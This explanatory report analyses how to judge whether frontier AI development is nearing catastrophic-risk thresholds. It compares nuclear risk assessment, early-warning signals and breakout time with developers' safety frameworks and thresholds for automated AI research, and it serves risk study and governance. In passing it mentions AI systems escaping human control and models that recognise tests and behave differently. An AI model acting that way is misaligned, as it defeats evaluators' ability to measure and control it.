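# Assessing Whether AI Development Is Approaching a Catastrophic-Risk Threshold

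## What the judgement is and how it differs from ordinary risk analysis

A catastrophic-risk threshold is a stated level of AI capability, computing infrastructure, speed of progress or expected harm beyond which catastrophe becomes a serious possibility unless protections are in place. Assessing whether AI development is approaching such a threshold means estimating how far current systems are from it, how fast they are getting closer, and whether the protections can be ready in time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) names the harms most often at issue: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, terrorists acquiring biological weapons, and AI systems escaping human control.

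The most important systems for this judgement are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. Familiar model families include OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. An agent is such a model running with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a task with many steps without a person typing each instruction. Researchers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and with looser tests called evaluations. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking thresholds to tests and protections. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) sets out the thinking behind these frameworks. It proposes that developers test for skills such as offensive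 hacking and weapon design during training as well as before release, early enough for the results to change a decision.

Public claims that the threshold is near are usually much looser than this. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) explains as AI improving itself without human direction, in ways that people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling. Burnham went further the same day, telling a committee of MPs "We're at the tipping point", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He was drawing on advice from the directors of the AI Security Institute, a government research body that evaluates frontier models. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham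 from AI Security Institute* (2026) is more guarded in the passages quoted by The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them.

Nobody can check Burnham's warning as it stands, because it names no test for having reached the tipping point, and "approaching" fits one two months away as well as one twenty years away. To make the warning checkable, Burnham would have to say what observation counts as arrival (perhaps a developer training a successor model with no person choosing the experiments), how far along development is today, and by what date he expects it to arrive. The claim would then be false if, say, people were still making most of the research decisions on that date. The directors' sentence is closer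 to being testable because it compares two speeds, but it uses the word "could", so it is still consistent with almost any outcome.

### Ordinary risk analysis

Other industries have long had to decide whether something is too dangerous. The general standard, ISO 31000 (*Risk management*, 2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Organisations that follow it identify risks, analyse them, evaluate the results, treat the risks and keep reviewing. Safety-critical industries use a narrower working definition, the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, and regulators then set a limit. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

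Nuclear engineers have the most developed way of producing such numbers, called probabilistic risk assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Level 3 PRA Project* sets out three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Modern analysts also ask how confident they are in those answers. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts first pick the outcome to prevent, usually damage to the reactor core. They list the events that could start it, estimate how often each occurs, and trace the combinations of failures that would have to follow. For each combination, they multiply the frequency of the starting event by the probabilities of the failures, then add the results together.

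For example, suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and two backup pumps each fail to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, and this route to core damage has a frequency of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ a year. Now suppose that one break in 1,000 also floods the pump room and disables both pumps. That route has a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year, ten times the first, so analysts look hard for single problems that can disable several components. The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ a year. If such an accident killed 200 people on average, the expected harm would be roughly 0.0002 deaths a year, which the regulator could compare with a limit.

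The calculation depends on three conditions. The plant has to stay much the same, so that this year's analysis still describes it next year. Analysts have to know how often pipes break and pumps fail. And the question has to be about the risk the plant poses now, because the calculation doesn't account for how the plant might change. These conditions matter more the further the analysis goes. The NRC attributes the small uncertainties in estimates of core damage to how well engineers understand a reactor's protective systems. Estimates of deaths and economic losses outside the plant have the largest uncertainties, because they depend on things like the wind.

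However, the method does not need a record of past catastrophes, which critics of its use for AI sometimes overlook. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace its first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose analysts broke a complex failure into smaller, observable events and assigned a probability to each. They could estimate the probability of a rare failure because they had data on the common events that make it up. ISO also stresses that ordinary risk management is iterative, but repeated reviews only work if they happen faster than the system changes.

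### Where AI breaks the conditions

The judgement is about the trajectory of capability over successive models, so even a perfect risk analysis of the current model would leave most of the question open. A developer who has tested that model still needs to assess later ones that nobody has trained yet. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) similarly distinguishes existing models, which evaluators can interact with directly, from future models, whose capabilities they have to infer.

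The location of the threshold is also uncertain. Engineers can look up the temperature at which reactor fuel melts, but there is no equivalent reference for the level of biological skill at which a model makes a pandemic a serious possibility, because that level depends on things outside the model. Koessler and colleagues mention the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors, and how well society has prepared. A new vaccine platform or terrorist group would move the threshold even if the models didn't change. The wording of a threshold can also change where it lies.

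An AI catastrophe has no past frequency, and the method nuclear engineers use to get around this problem is mostly unavailable for AI. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that nobody can yet break a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as one can with generators and transformers. The system may also fail in ways its designers never listed. They propose keeping the structure of the method while replacing exact probabilities with broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and writing down every assumption. This is sensible but less precise, since a band one order of magnitude wide can contain both a risk that a regulator would accept and one ten times larger.

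Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly, sometimes without any new model. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from computer security. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a class of software flaws, on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the surrounding software and tools that let it work through a problem. It exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Anyone who had used the first figure to judge how close AI was to a dangerous level of hacking skill would have been badly wrong within months.

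AI also presents two difficulties that do not arise with a pump or a pipe. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and AI systems that help with AI research may speed up their own progress towards the threshold.

### Gap, speed and lead time

The judgement comes down to three quantities. The gap, G, is the distance between the most capable current model and the threshold, on whatever scale states the threshold. The speed, v, is how much of that distance developers cover in a month. The lead time, L, is the number of months it takes to put adequate protections in place once someone gives a warning. At constant speed the time left is G divided by v, and the trajectory is too close when

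G / v < L

A trajectory can therefore be too close to the threshold even when every existing model is harmless. But a model just under the threshold can be no cause for alarm if progress has become very slow or the protections are already operating.

On an invented scale, the threshold is 100, the best model scores 88 and scores rise by one point a month, so 12 months are left. If the protections take nine months, there are three to spare. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

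| Assumption changed | Time left | Compared with a lead time of 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | Enough, with 3 months to spare |
| Threshold really at 106 | 18 months | Enough, with 9 months to spare |
| Threshold really at 94 | 6 months | Too close |
| Speed of 2 points a month | 6 months | Too close |
| Speed starts at 1 point a month and doubles every 6 months | About 7.5 months | Too close |
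| Test results already 3 months old | 9 months | No margin left |

None of these changes is extreme, but most of them reverse the verdict or use up the margin. The doubling case is the least intuitive. The model still starts 12 points away and moves at one point a month at first, but the time left is more than a third shorter than it appears.

The developer also has to allow for the time between tests. If it tests every four months, the time left could fall below the lead time the day after a test, and the developer would not find out until the next one. To be safe, it has to act once the time left falls below the lead time plus the interval, here 9 + 4 = 13 months. At one point a month, this puts the early-warning threshold (a lower threshold, set so that crossing it leaves time to act) at 87. The model in the example scores 88, so on these figures work on protections should already have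 begun, even though the 12 months left exceed the nine-month lead time.

Tests also tend to understate capability. A model that completes a task can certainly do it, but one that fails may only have lacked better tools or prompting, as GPT-4 Turbo did. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. Where the test tasks are a fair proxy for the dangerous ones, the measured gap in the inequality is therefore the largest the true gap can be, and the time left calculated from it is a maximum. Test results can show that a trajectory is too close far more easily than they can show that it is not.

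Barnett and Thiergart criticize the idea of an early-warning threshold more directly. Developers look for precursor capabilities, which are easier skills that ought to appear before the dangerous ones, and treat the distance between the two as a safety buffer. If the buffer is smaller than expected, models may cross it between two scheduled tests. More frequent testing or a lower early-warning threshold deals with that. But the precursor and the dangerous skill may also arrive together, for instance because a single improvement in training produces both, and then no testing schedule is frequent enough. They do not estimate how often this happens. Their argument is a good reason to put a wide range around G and to distrust anyone who quotes it to the nearest point, but it does not show that an estimate of G is worthless.

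Lead time gets less attention than the other two quantities, although it is often the easiest to find out. A filter on a model's answers, a secure data centre and an international treaty take very different amounts of time to put in place, and L is the lead time of the slowest protection that is necessary. For example, Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, with the leaders' summit in November, but conceded to MPs that the world could not wait until then to act, as The Straits Times reported. The summit was about a year away. Taken literally, the concession means that the time left may be shorter than the compact's lead time, which is a more definite and useful claim than "approaching a dangerous tipping point".

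### Three older ways of judging nearness

"Tipping point" has a stricter meaning in ecology and climate science than in politics. It is the point at which a small further push sends a system, such as a lake or an ice sheet, into a different state from which it does not easily return. In 2009 Marten Scheffer and colleagues published an influential review in *Nature* on whether such systems show warning signs beforehand. The idea is that the forces that return a stable system to its usual state after a disturbance weaken near a tipping point, so recovery takes longer. Physicists call this critical slowing down. *Unifying deterministic and stochastic ecological dynamics via a landscape-flux approach* (2021) explains that fluctuations then grow larger and last longer.

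In a simple model, a lake's deviation from its normal state each month is α times the previous month's deviation, plus a random shock of variance σ². The long-run variance of the deviation is σ² / (1 − α²). This is 1.3σ² when α is 0.5 and 5.3σ² when α is 0.9, where the lake recovers slowly. As α approaches 1, the variance grows without limit. An observer can see the variance and the month-to-month correlation rise without knowing where the tipping point is.

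This method does not carry over to AI, though it would be useful there because nobody knows where the threshold lies either. It needs a system that returns to a resting state, and AI capability, which developers deliberately increase, has none. Greater variance in benchmark scores would therefore not be a sign of anything in particular.

The method has a mixed record even in the fields it came from. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, found that the error rates of common indicators can be severe even under favourable assumptions. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, reviewed systems that shift abruptly without first slowing down and others that slow down without shifting. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) reports that in some systems with several interacting variables,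 the signals appear only very near the tipping point. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), the temperature inside a hive gave no usable notice of a colony's collapse.

Asking for error rates transfers to AI, and so does a finding about speed. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports experiments on a heated device in which sound and heat can reinforce each other until violent oscillations set in. The faster the experimenters drove the device towards that point, the less warning they had, and the relation followed an inverse power law. The time left in G / v has the same form, so doubling the speed halves it.

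Volcanologists give warnings without a precise threshold. Before Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, the country's volcanology institute used a five-level scale, on which level 3 meant that an eruption was possible within two weeks and level 4 within 24 hours. The institute raised the alert from level 3 to level 5 between 5 and 9 June, and tens of thousands of people had left by the time of the main eruption on 15 June. The scale linked uncertain evidence about the volcano to a rough time frame, and so to what people nearby should do. AI safety frameworks also use tiers with actions attached, but they usually leave out the time frame. Volcanologists can also calibrate their warnings against records of many past eruptions, and they still fail to predict some. Japan's Mount Ontake was at the lowest of five alert levels when it erupted in September 2014 and left 63 people dead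 or missing. AI developers have no such record, but unlike volcanologists, they can stop the activity that creates the risk.

Nuclear breakout time is the closest match to gap, speed and lead time. It is the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The gap is the material still missing, and the speed is the output of the enrichment centrifuges. If a country needed 25 kilograms and could make 2.5 a month, breakout would take ten months, and doubling the centrifuges would cut this to five. Governments compare the result with the time they would need to detect the attempt and respond. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran kept the gap larger by limiting the stock of enriched uranium, and the speed lower by limiting the number of centrifuges. The US government said this lengthened breakout from two or three months to at least a year.

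As with nuclear breakout, nearness to an AI threshold can be stated in months and compared with the time needed to respond. Breakout time covers only the material, and building a working weapon takes longer. Similarly, a model that crosses a capability threshold is still some way from causing deaths. AI differs from the nuclear case in two ways. First, a government has to decide to break out, whereas AI companies move towards the threshold in the ordinary course of business. Second, the nuclear threshold has an internationally recognised measure. The 25 kilograms in the example is close to the International Atomic Energy Agency's "significant quantity" of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, the approximate amount at which the agency can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb. Its inspectors can weigh what a country holds and compare it with that figure. No international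 body has set a comparable figure for AI capability, and the companies write their own.

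## Stating the threshold so that evidence can show it crossed

An AI threshold can be defined by an amount of expected harm, a capability, a rate of progress, or a precursor ability that has to appear before the dangerous one. Legislators also use the computing power used in training as a first filter for models that deserve scrutiny. People ultimately care about harm, but nobody can observe the harm that a model has yet to cause. An evaluator can get a test score in an afternoon, but the score may have little to do with harm. Anyone who writes a threshold therefore has to balance how closely it relates to harm against how easily it can be measured.

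### How much harm counts as catastrophic

Two American state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define catastrophic risk by the harm involved. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the same threshold for both: a risk is catastrophic if it materially contributes to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, the damage must come from a single incident, so 2,000 separate frauds of $1 million each would not meet the threshold.

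OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher threshold, defining "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If that means at least 2,000 people and at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is at least 40 times the legal one for casualties and 200 times for damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figure. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems, and addresses SB 53's definition in separate documents. An attack that killed 300 people would therefore be a catastrophe under California law, but would not be severe harm under OpenAI's definition and probably not a catastrophe under Anthropic's. A claim that a model poses no catastrophic risk means little unless the definition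 is stated.

None of these definitions puts a number on likelihood, so none is yet a risk threshold. Regulators in older industries usually specify both severity and likelihood. Koessler and colleagues report, for example, that British nuclear regulators treat the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. But AI regulators could not simply copy a number from another industry, because the accepted frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people varies between industries and countries from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion.

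### From tolerable harm to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues find risk thresholds attractive mainly because they refer directly to the harm society cares about, whereas a capability threshold may single out a skill that turns out to be harmless. Measuring harm in deaths or dollars also lets a company hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. Fixing the limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide, once it has seen the estimate, that the risk is acceptable after all.

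The main difficulty is that the estimates are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A company also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of an attack to a different assessor, which makes it harder for anyone to skew the overall estimate.

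They conclude that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds, and that decisions should be based mainly on the capability thresholds, because evaluators can test a capability much more reliably than they can estimate a risk. To set a capability threshold, a company or regulator decides how much risk is tolerable, models how a capability could lead to the harm, and finds the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

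Here is an invented example. A government will tolerate at most one extra successful biological attack per 1,000 years because of a model, which is R = 0.001 a year. Suppose that N = 20 groups a year attempt such an attack, and that without AI each has a probability of success of p = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. If the model multiplies that probability by m, the expected number of extra attacks is N × p × (m − 1) a year. Setting this equal to R gives

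m = 1 + R / (N × p) = 1 + 0.001 / 0.0002 = 6

A model then reaches the capability threshold if it makes a group six times as likely to succeed. Unlike a rate of one attack every 1,000 years, this increase is something evaluators can at least approximate, by comparing people who attempt parts of the task with and without the model.

The threshold depends on N and p, which are both guesses. If N × p were ten times larger, the threshold would be 1.5 instead of 6, and if ten times smaller, it would be 51. This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform the choice of capability threshold but not dictate it. They also think companies have mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that is, which can make a threshold too strict.

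Capability thresholds can be hard to test because of their wording. Until May 2026, Anthropic's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons was a model's ability to "significantly help" capable groups make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded in its published test report for Claude Opus 4.7 that many models already gave such help if the words were taken at face value, but called this "a very literal reading" that missed the risk it had in mind. If a model can meet a threshold's wording without crossing the threshold, evidence can't show whether any model has crossed it.

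Anthropic has since rewritten the threshold. A model now crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a scarce specialist (one of perhaps a few hundred in the world) to take a novel weapon from design to deployment. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Evaluators would still have to use judgement, but they could at least describe an experiment that would help answer the question.

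A threshold, however well worded, matters only to a company that has adopted it. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed the model as "High" for cybersecurity, the lower of its two thresholds, and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the result required no action under that policy. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that would have applied to both. A model would cross it with any complete run within a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This threshold is exact, but attacking a simulated network is still different from attacking a real one.

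OpenAI has since declared its higher "Critical" threshold crossed as well. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had thought only that Astra might have reached this level, and had begun rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The episode shows that a developer can find that its own model has crossed a threshold and say so before release.

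### Three thresholds for automated AI research

Harm is a poor basis for setting a threshold for AI systems that do AI research. These systems threaten people mainly by making every other danger arrive sooner, including misuse and loss of control, and Anterola and colleagues judge that nobody can yet model the routes to harm because there is no precedent. The three leading developers all base their thresholds on the speed of AI progress instead. The Google DeepMind wording below is from the September 2025 version of its framework, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues.

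| Developer | Speed that counts as crossing | Baseline | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Double the rate of progress in overall capabilities, plausibly due in large part to automated research | The rate expected without significant AI contributions, and the fastest sustained rate seen without them | As much progress in one year as in two at baseline |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new model generation in one fifth of the time | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "Several months" |
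| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress "substantially accelerating" after use of the model in AI development | "Historical rates" | None given |

Anthropic and OpenAI each also have a second way to meet the threshold that does not depend on speed. Anthropic would consider it met if models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. OpenAI's alternative is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".

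Anthropic's "double" refers to the rate of progress, so it means two normal years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold. Doubling the rate of progress also differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

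A clarification from July 2026 makes Anthropic's threshold harder to reach. Suppose progress has been running at 10 points a year. A chip shortage would reduce that to 5, but AI systems doing research keep it at 10. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without them. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, because overall progress is no faster than before and might continue at the same pace. The company wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

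OpenAI's wording gives the example of a step like the one from its o1 model to o3 being completed in four weeks. If that is a fifth of the time it took in 2024, the normal time was about 20 weeks.

A fivefold speed-up sounds far more demanding than a doubling, but Anterola and colleagues show that the two can amount to the same quantity of extra progress. They assume that both companies start from the same baseline rate, r₀, and that capability grows exponentially. After t years at a faster rate r, capability exceeds what the baseline would have produced by a factor of

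e^((r − r₀)t)

At Anthropic's rate, r = 2r₀ for one year, so the exponent is (2r₀ − r₀) × 1 = r₀. At OpenAI's rate, r = 5r₀ for m months, so the exponent is (5r₀ − r₀) × m/12 = r₀m/3. The exponents are equal when m = 3.

The result is the same if capability grows linearly. If the baseline is one unit of progress a month, a year at Anthropic's rate yields 24 units instead of 12, and three months at OpenAI's rate yield 15 instead of three. Either way, progress ends up 12 units, or a full year, ahead of trend. On this basis, Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for the industry of AI progress at five times the trend rate or more for at least three months. They consider Google DeepMind's looser wording compatible with it.

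The match depends on both assumptions. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's threshold allows an excess of 24 units, twice as much as Anthropic's. And if progress in 2024 was already faster than the longer-run trend, five times the 2024 rate is more than five times the trend.

More importantly, the thresholds are not interchangeable even when they imply the same excess. At k times the baseline rate, a company gets a year ahead of schedule in 12 / (k − 1) months, which is 12 months at double speed, six at triple speed and three at five times the baseline. A company running steadily at triple speed would be two years ahead after 12 months but would never meet OpenAI's speed condition. Both slow and fast accelerations would cross a threshold stated as accumulated excess, such as 12 months' worth.

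### The complaint that OpenAI's threshold comes too late

The online essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes the threshold as permissive and impossible to measure. If "several months" means six, then at five times the normal speed OpenAI would make 30 months' worth of ordinary progress before the threshold counted as crossed. Progress made while accelerating to that speed would add more, so the essay estimates a total of roughly three years. If "several months" means three, the total is 15 months plus the progress made during the acceleration, which is less alarming but still long compared with the time most protections take. The essay also rejects the superhuman research scientist as a threshold, arguing that waiting for a model to outdo the best human researchers leaves no time to act.

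The essay notes that OpenAI has not defined a "generational" improvement. Even the best-studied trend, in the efficiency of training algorithms, is uncertain by a factor of three: Epoch AI, a research group, puts the doubling time between 4.5 and 14.3 months. The essay concludes that a fivefold acceleration over a few months might be undetectable within that uncertainty. This goes too far for the long-run trend, since a factor of five is well outside a threefold range. But a few months may contain only two or three new models, and a rate estimated from so few is much less certain than one estimated from years of releases.

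Anterola and colleagues accept that a threshold of this kind measures gains made before the newest model could help with research, so the next gains should come faster still. They see this as an advantage in a minimum standard, because a company that objects to acting even then would struggle to say when it would act. This is a good reason for every company to adopt the fivefold rule as a minimum, but not for relying on it as a warning. If a dangerous capability is 20 months away at the normal speed, it is four months away at five times that speed. A developer that spends three of those months confirming that the acceleration is real has one month left to act.

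OpenAI also has an earlier threshold for self-improvement, called "High." A model reaches it when its effect, compared with 2024, equals giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI says it should have made significant progress on the larger safety investments by then. This partly answers the complaint about timing, but this threshold is no easier to measure, because OpenAI gives no method for determining when a model's effect is that large.

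The essay proposes replacing the speed rule with a limit on a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Development would halt when an independent body judged that the horizon had reached two months, about what a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. By the essay's estimate, this would leave roughly two years to prepare at the current doubling time of about 3.5 months. METR, the research organisation that measures time horizons, would first need new tasks because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, by May 2026 its test contained few that the best models could not complete. Somebody would have to build and validate tasks that take a skilled person two months.

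### Precursor abilities

If a threshold can only be confirmed after it has been crossed, earlier warning has to come from another measure. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes that developers track the smaller skills that make up a dangerous capability. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, calls these "but for" skills because the dangerous act would be impossible without them. Developers would sort the skills into zones, from basic abilities to those just short of the dangerous one. They would tell government AI safety institutes as soon as they found a new precursor, before releasing the model, and the institutes would alert one another. Apollo also wants safety frameworks to use the zones as tripwires and standards bodies to agree on a common list.

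If a skill is truly necessary for a dangerous capability, a model that lacks the skill cannot have the capability, but a model that has it may still lack other necessary skills. Testing for precursors is therefore better for ruling out a dangerous capability than for showing that a model has it, provided that evaluators have tried hard enough to bring the skill out.

In biology, a badly chosen precursor can mislead. According to Anterola and colleagues, leading models had nearly reached the ceiling on tests of planning a biological attack by 2026, but the measured uplift they provided over the whole process remained low and uneven. Anyone who had treated planning skill as the warning would have raised the alarm long ago and would have no signal left for the stages that still hold attackers back. Anterola and colleagues would count only uplift at those stages, which are obtaining the agent,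 turning it into a weapon and delivering it. But no published test measures that uplift well, so nobody can apply their threshold yet.

Barnett and Thiergart warn that a precursor and the dangerous skill may arrive together. The same problem could affect Apollo's zones, which help only if models spend some time in each.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a simpler early warning, an "alert threshold" for each critical capability level, designed to show that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. Any early-warning threshold needs this allowance for the gap between tests. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the alert. Since April 2026 Google has also tracked some lower capability levels at which it expects significant but less than severe risks.

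### The objection that no level marks the danger

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the search for a dangerous level of capability is misguided. They argue that safety depends on how a model is used and is not a property of the model itself. The same persuasive email could be a newsletter or part of a fraud, and whether the fraud works depends on the link in the email, the recipient's spam filter and the bank's checks. They also expect new capabilities to change the world only as fast as people and organisations adopt them, so they don't expect any level of capability to bring sudden consequences. They want governments to focus on society's defences.

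The invented calculation above supports much of this, because the allowable increase in attackers' chance of success varies with outside conditions even when the model is the same. With 20 groups attempting an attack, the model could multiply each group's chance of success by six before the risk exceeded the limit. With 100 groups, it could only double that chance. If there were 20 groups but suppliers began screening orders for synthetic DNA, cutting each group's chance by a factor of ten, the model could multiply the remaining chance by 51 before the risk exceeded the limit.

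But this only shows that the threshold moves. For any given set of attackers and defences, there is still a level of capability at which the risk becomes too high, and whoever sets the threshold can write down those conditions and redo the calculation when they change. Koessler and colleagues agree that attackers and defences matter as much as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but they keep capability as the trigger because it is the part that evaluators can measure. The objection is more damaging in practice, because the conditions are so poorly known that the calculated answer could be anywhere between 1.5 and 51.

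A threshold can also directly account for how a model is deployed. Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 when the public can use the model over the internet. The factor is lower when only vetted customers have access, and can be higher when anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. Whether a capability is acceptable can therefore depend on how the model is released.

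Koessler and colleagues would concentrate on single events in which AI causes large-scale harm and no other company stands between the developer and the victims. They are responding to critics who compare AI models to electricity, a general-purpose technology whose makers cannot foresee or answer for every use. They take the objection seriously but note that courts face the same problem whenever a harm has many causes, and deal with it by limiting which effects count.

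The objection is weakest for automated AI research. There the developer is also the user, so adoption can be fast, and spam filters and bank checks are no help. A threshold based on the speed of progress also accounts for the effect of any bottlenecks. If chip shortages or slow experiments hold AI researchers back, progress will not accelerate and the developer will not cross the threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own remedy, better defences, also needs some kind of threshold. Defences take time to build, and their builders have to know what level of attack to prepare for and by when.

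### Four questions for a usable threshold

Before relying on a threshold, an assessor should be able to say what is measured, who measures it, what the baseline is, and which result would show that the threshold has been crossed.

The threshold has to be defined by something that different people could measure and get about the same answer, such as a score on a fixed set of tasks, rather than by a phrase like "substantially accelerating."

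Who does the measuring matters most for AI research, because the companies hold the best evidence. Google uses information about its own research progress to judge whether it is near its thresholds, reasoning that no outsider is likely to put more effort into AI research than it does. That may give it the best evidence, but it also leaves the company assessing itself. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that in OpenAI's test report for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator.

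The baseline should not move. Suppose ten successive models each make an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the last one did. No single release looks alarming, but together they multiply the chance of success by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, which exceeds the sixfold limit in the earlier example. OpenAI avoids this problem in biology by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. Koessler and colleagues point out a further danger when baselines include competitors' models, which is that each company can justify recklessness by pointing to the expected recklessness of the others.

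Finally, the result that counts as crossing the threshold has to be fixed before the test. OpenAI's recent plan for thresholds shared by all developers suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, but does not yet set the exact threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

Anterola and colleagues worked through a case in which all four answers are available. They measured progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, using scores Anthropic had published from its own version of the index. The baseline was the improvement from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. Crossing the threshold required progress at five times that rate over at least three months. Claude Mythos Preview scored 161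 in April 2026, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the baseline, so Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

The scores cannot show how much of the acceleration came from AI doing research rather than from more computing power or staff. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking those inputs for a sudden change, but they also argue that faster progress may justify more protection whatever its cause, because existing defences have less time to adapt. At 2.7 times the baseline, Anthropic would be a year ahead of its old trend after about seven months, without coming close to the fivefold rate.

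## Measuring what current models can do

To estimate the gap, assessors first need a measure of the best current model's ability. They usually use METR's time horizon, which expresses ability in human working time, or the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on a common scale. The time horizon is easier to interpret, but it became hard to measure in early 2026.

### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon and measured it on self-contained software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score. The easiest tasks in the original suite, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take people a few seconds. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing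 a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it times professionals with about five years' experience on average, who get the same instructions as the models and try to finish as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people take two hours and eight hours, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses expert estimates.

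METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who know little about the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own software issues to fix, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

Next, METR runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve relating success to task length. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

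p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the predicted probability of success and t is the length of the task. The fit chooses h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

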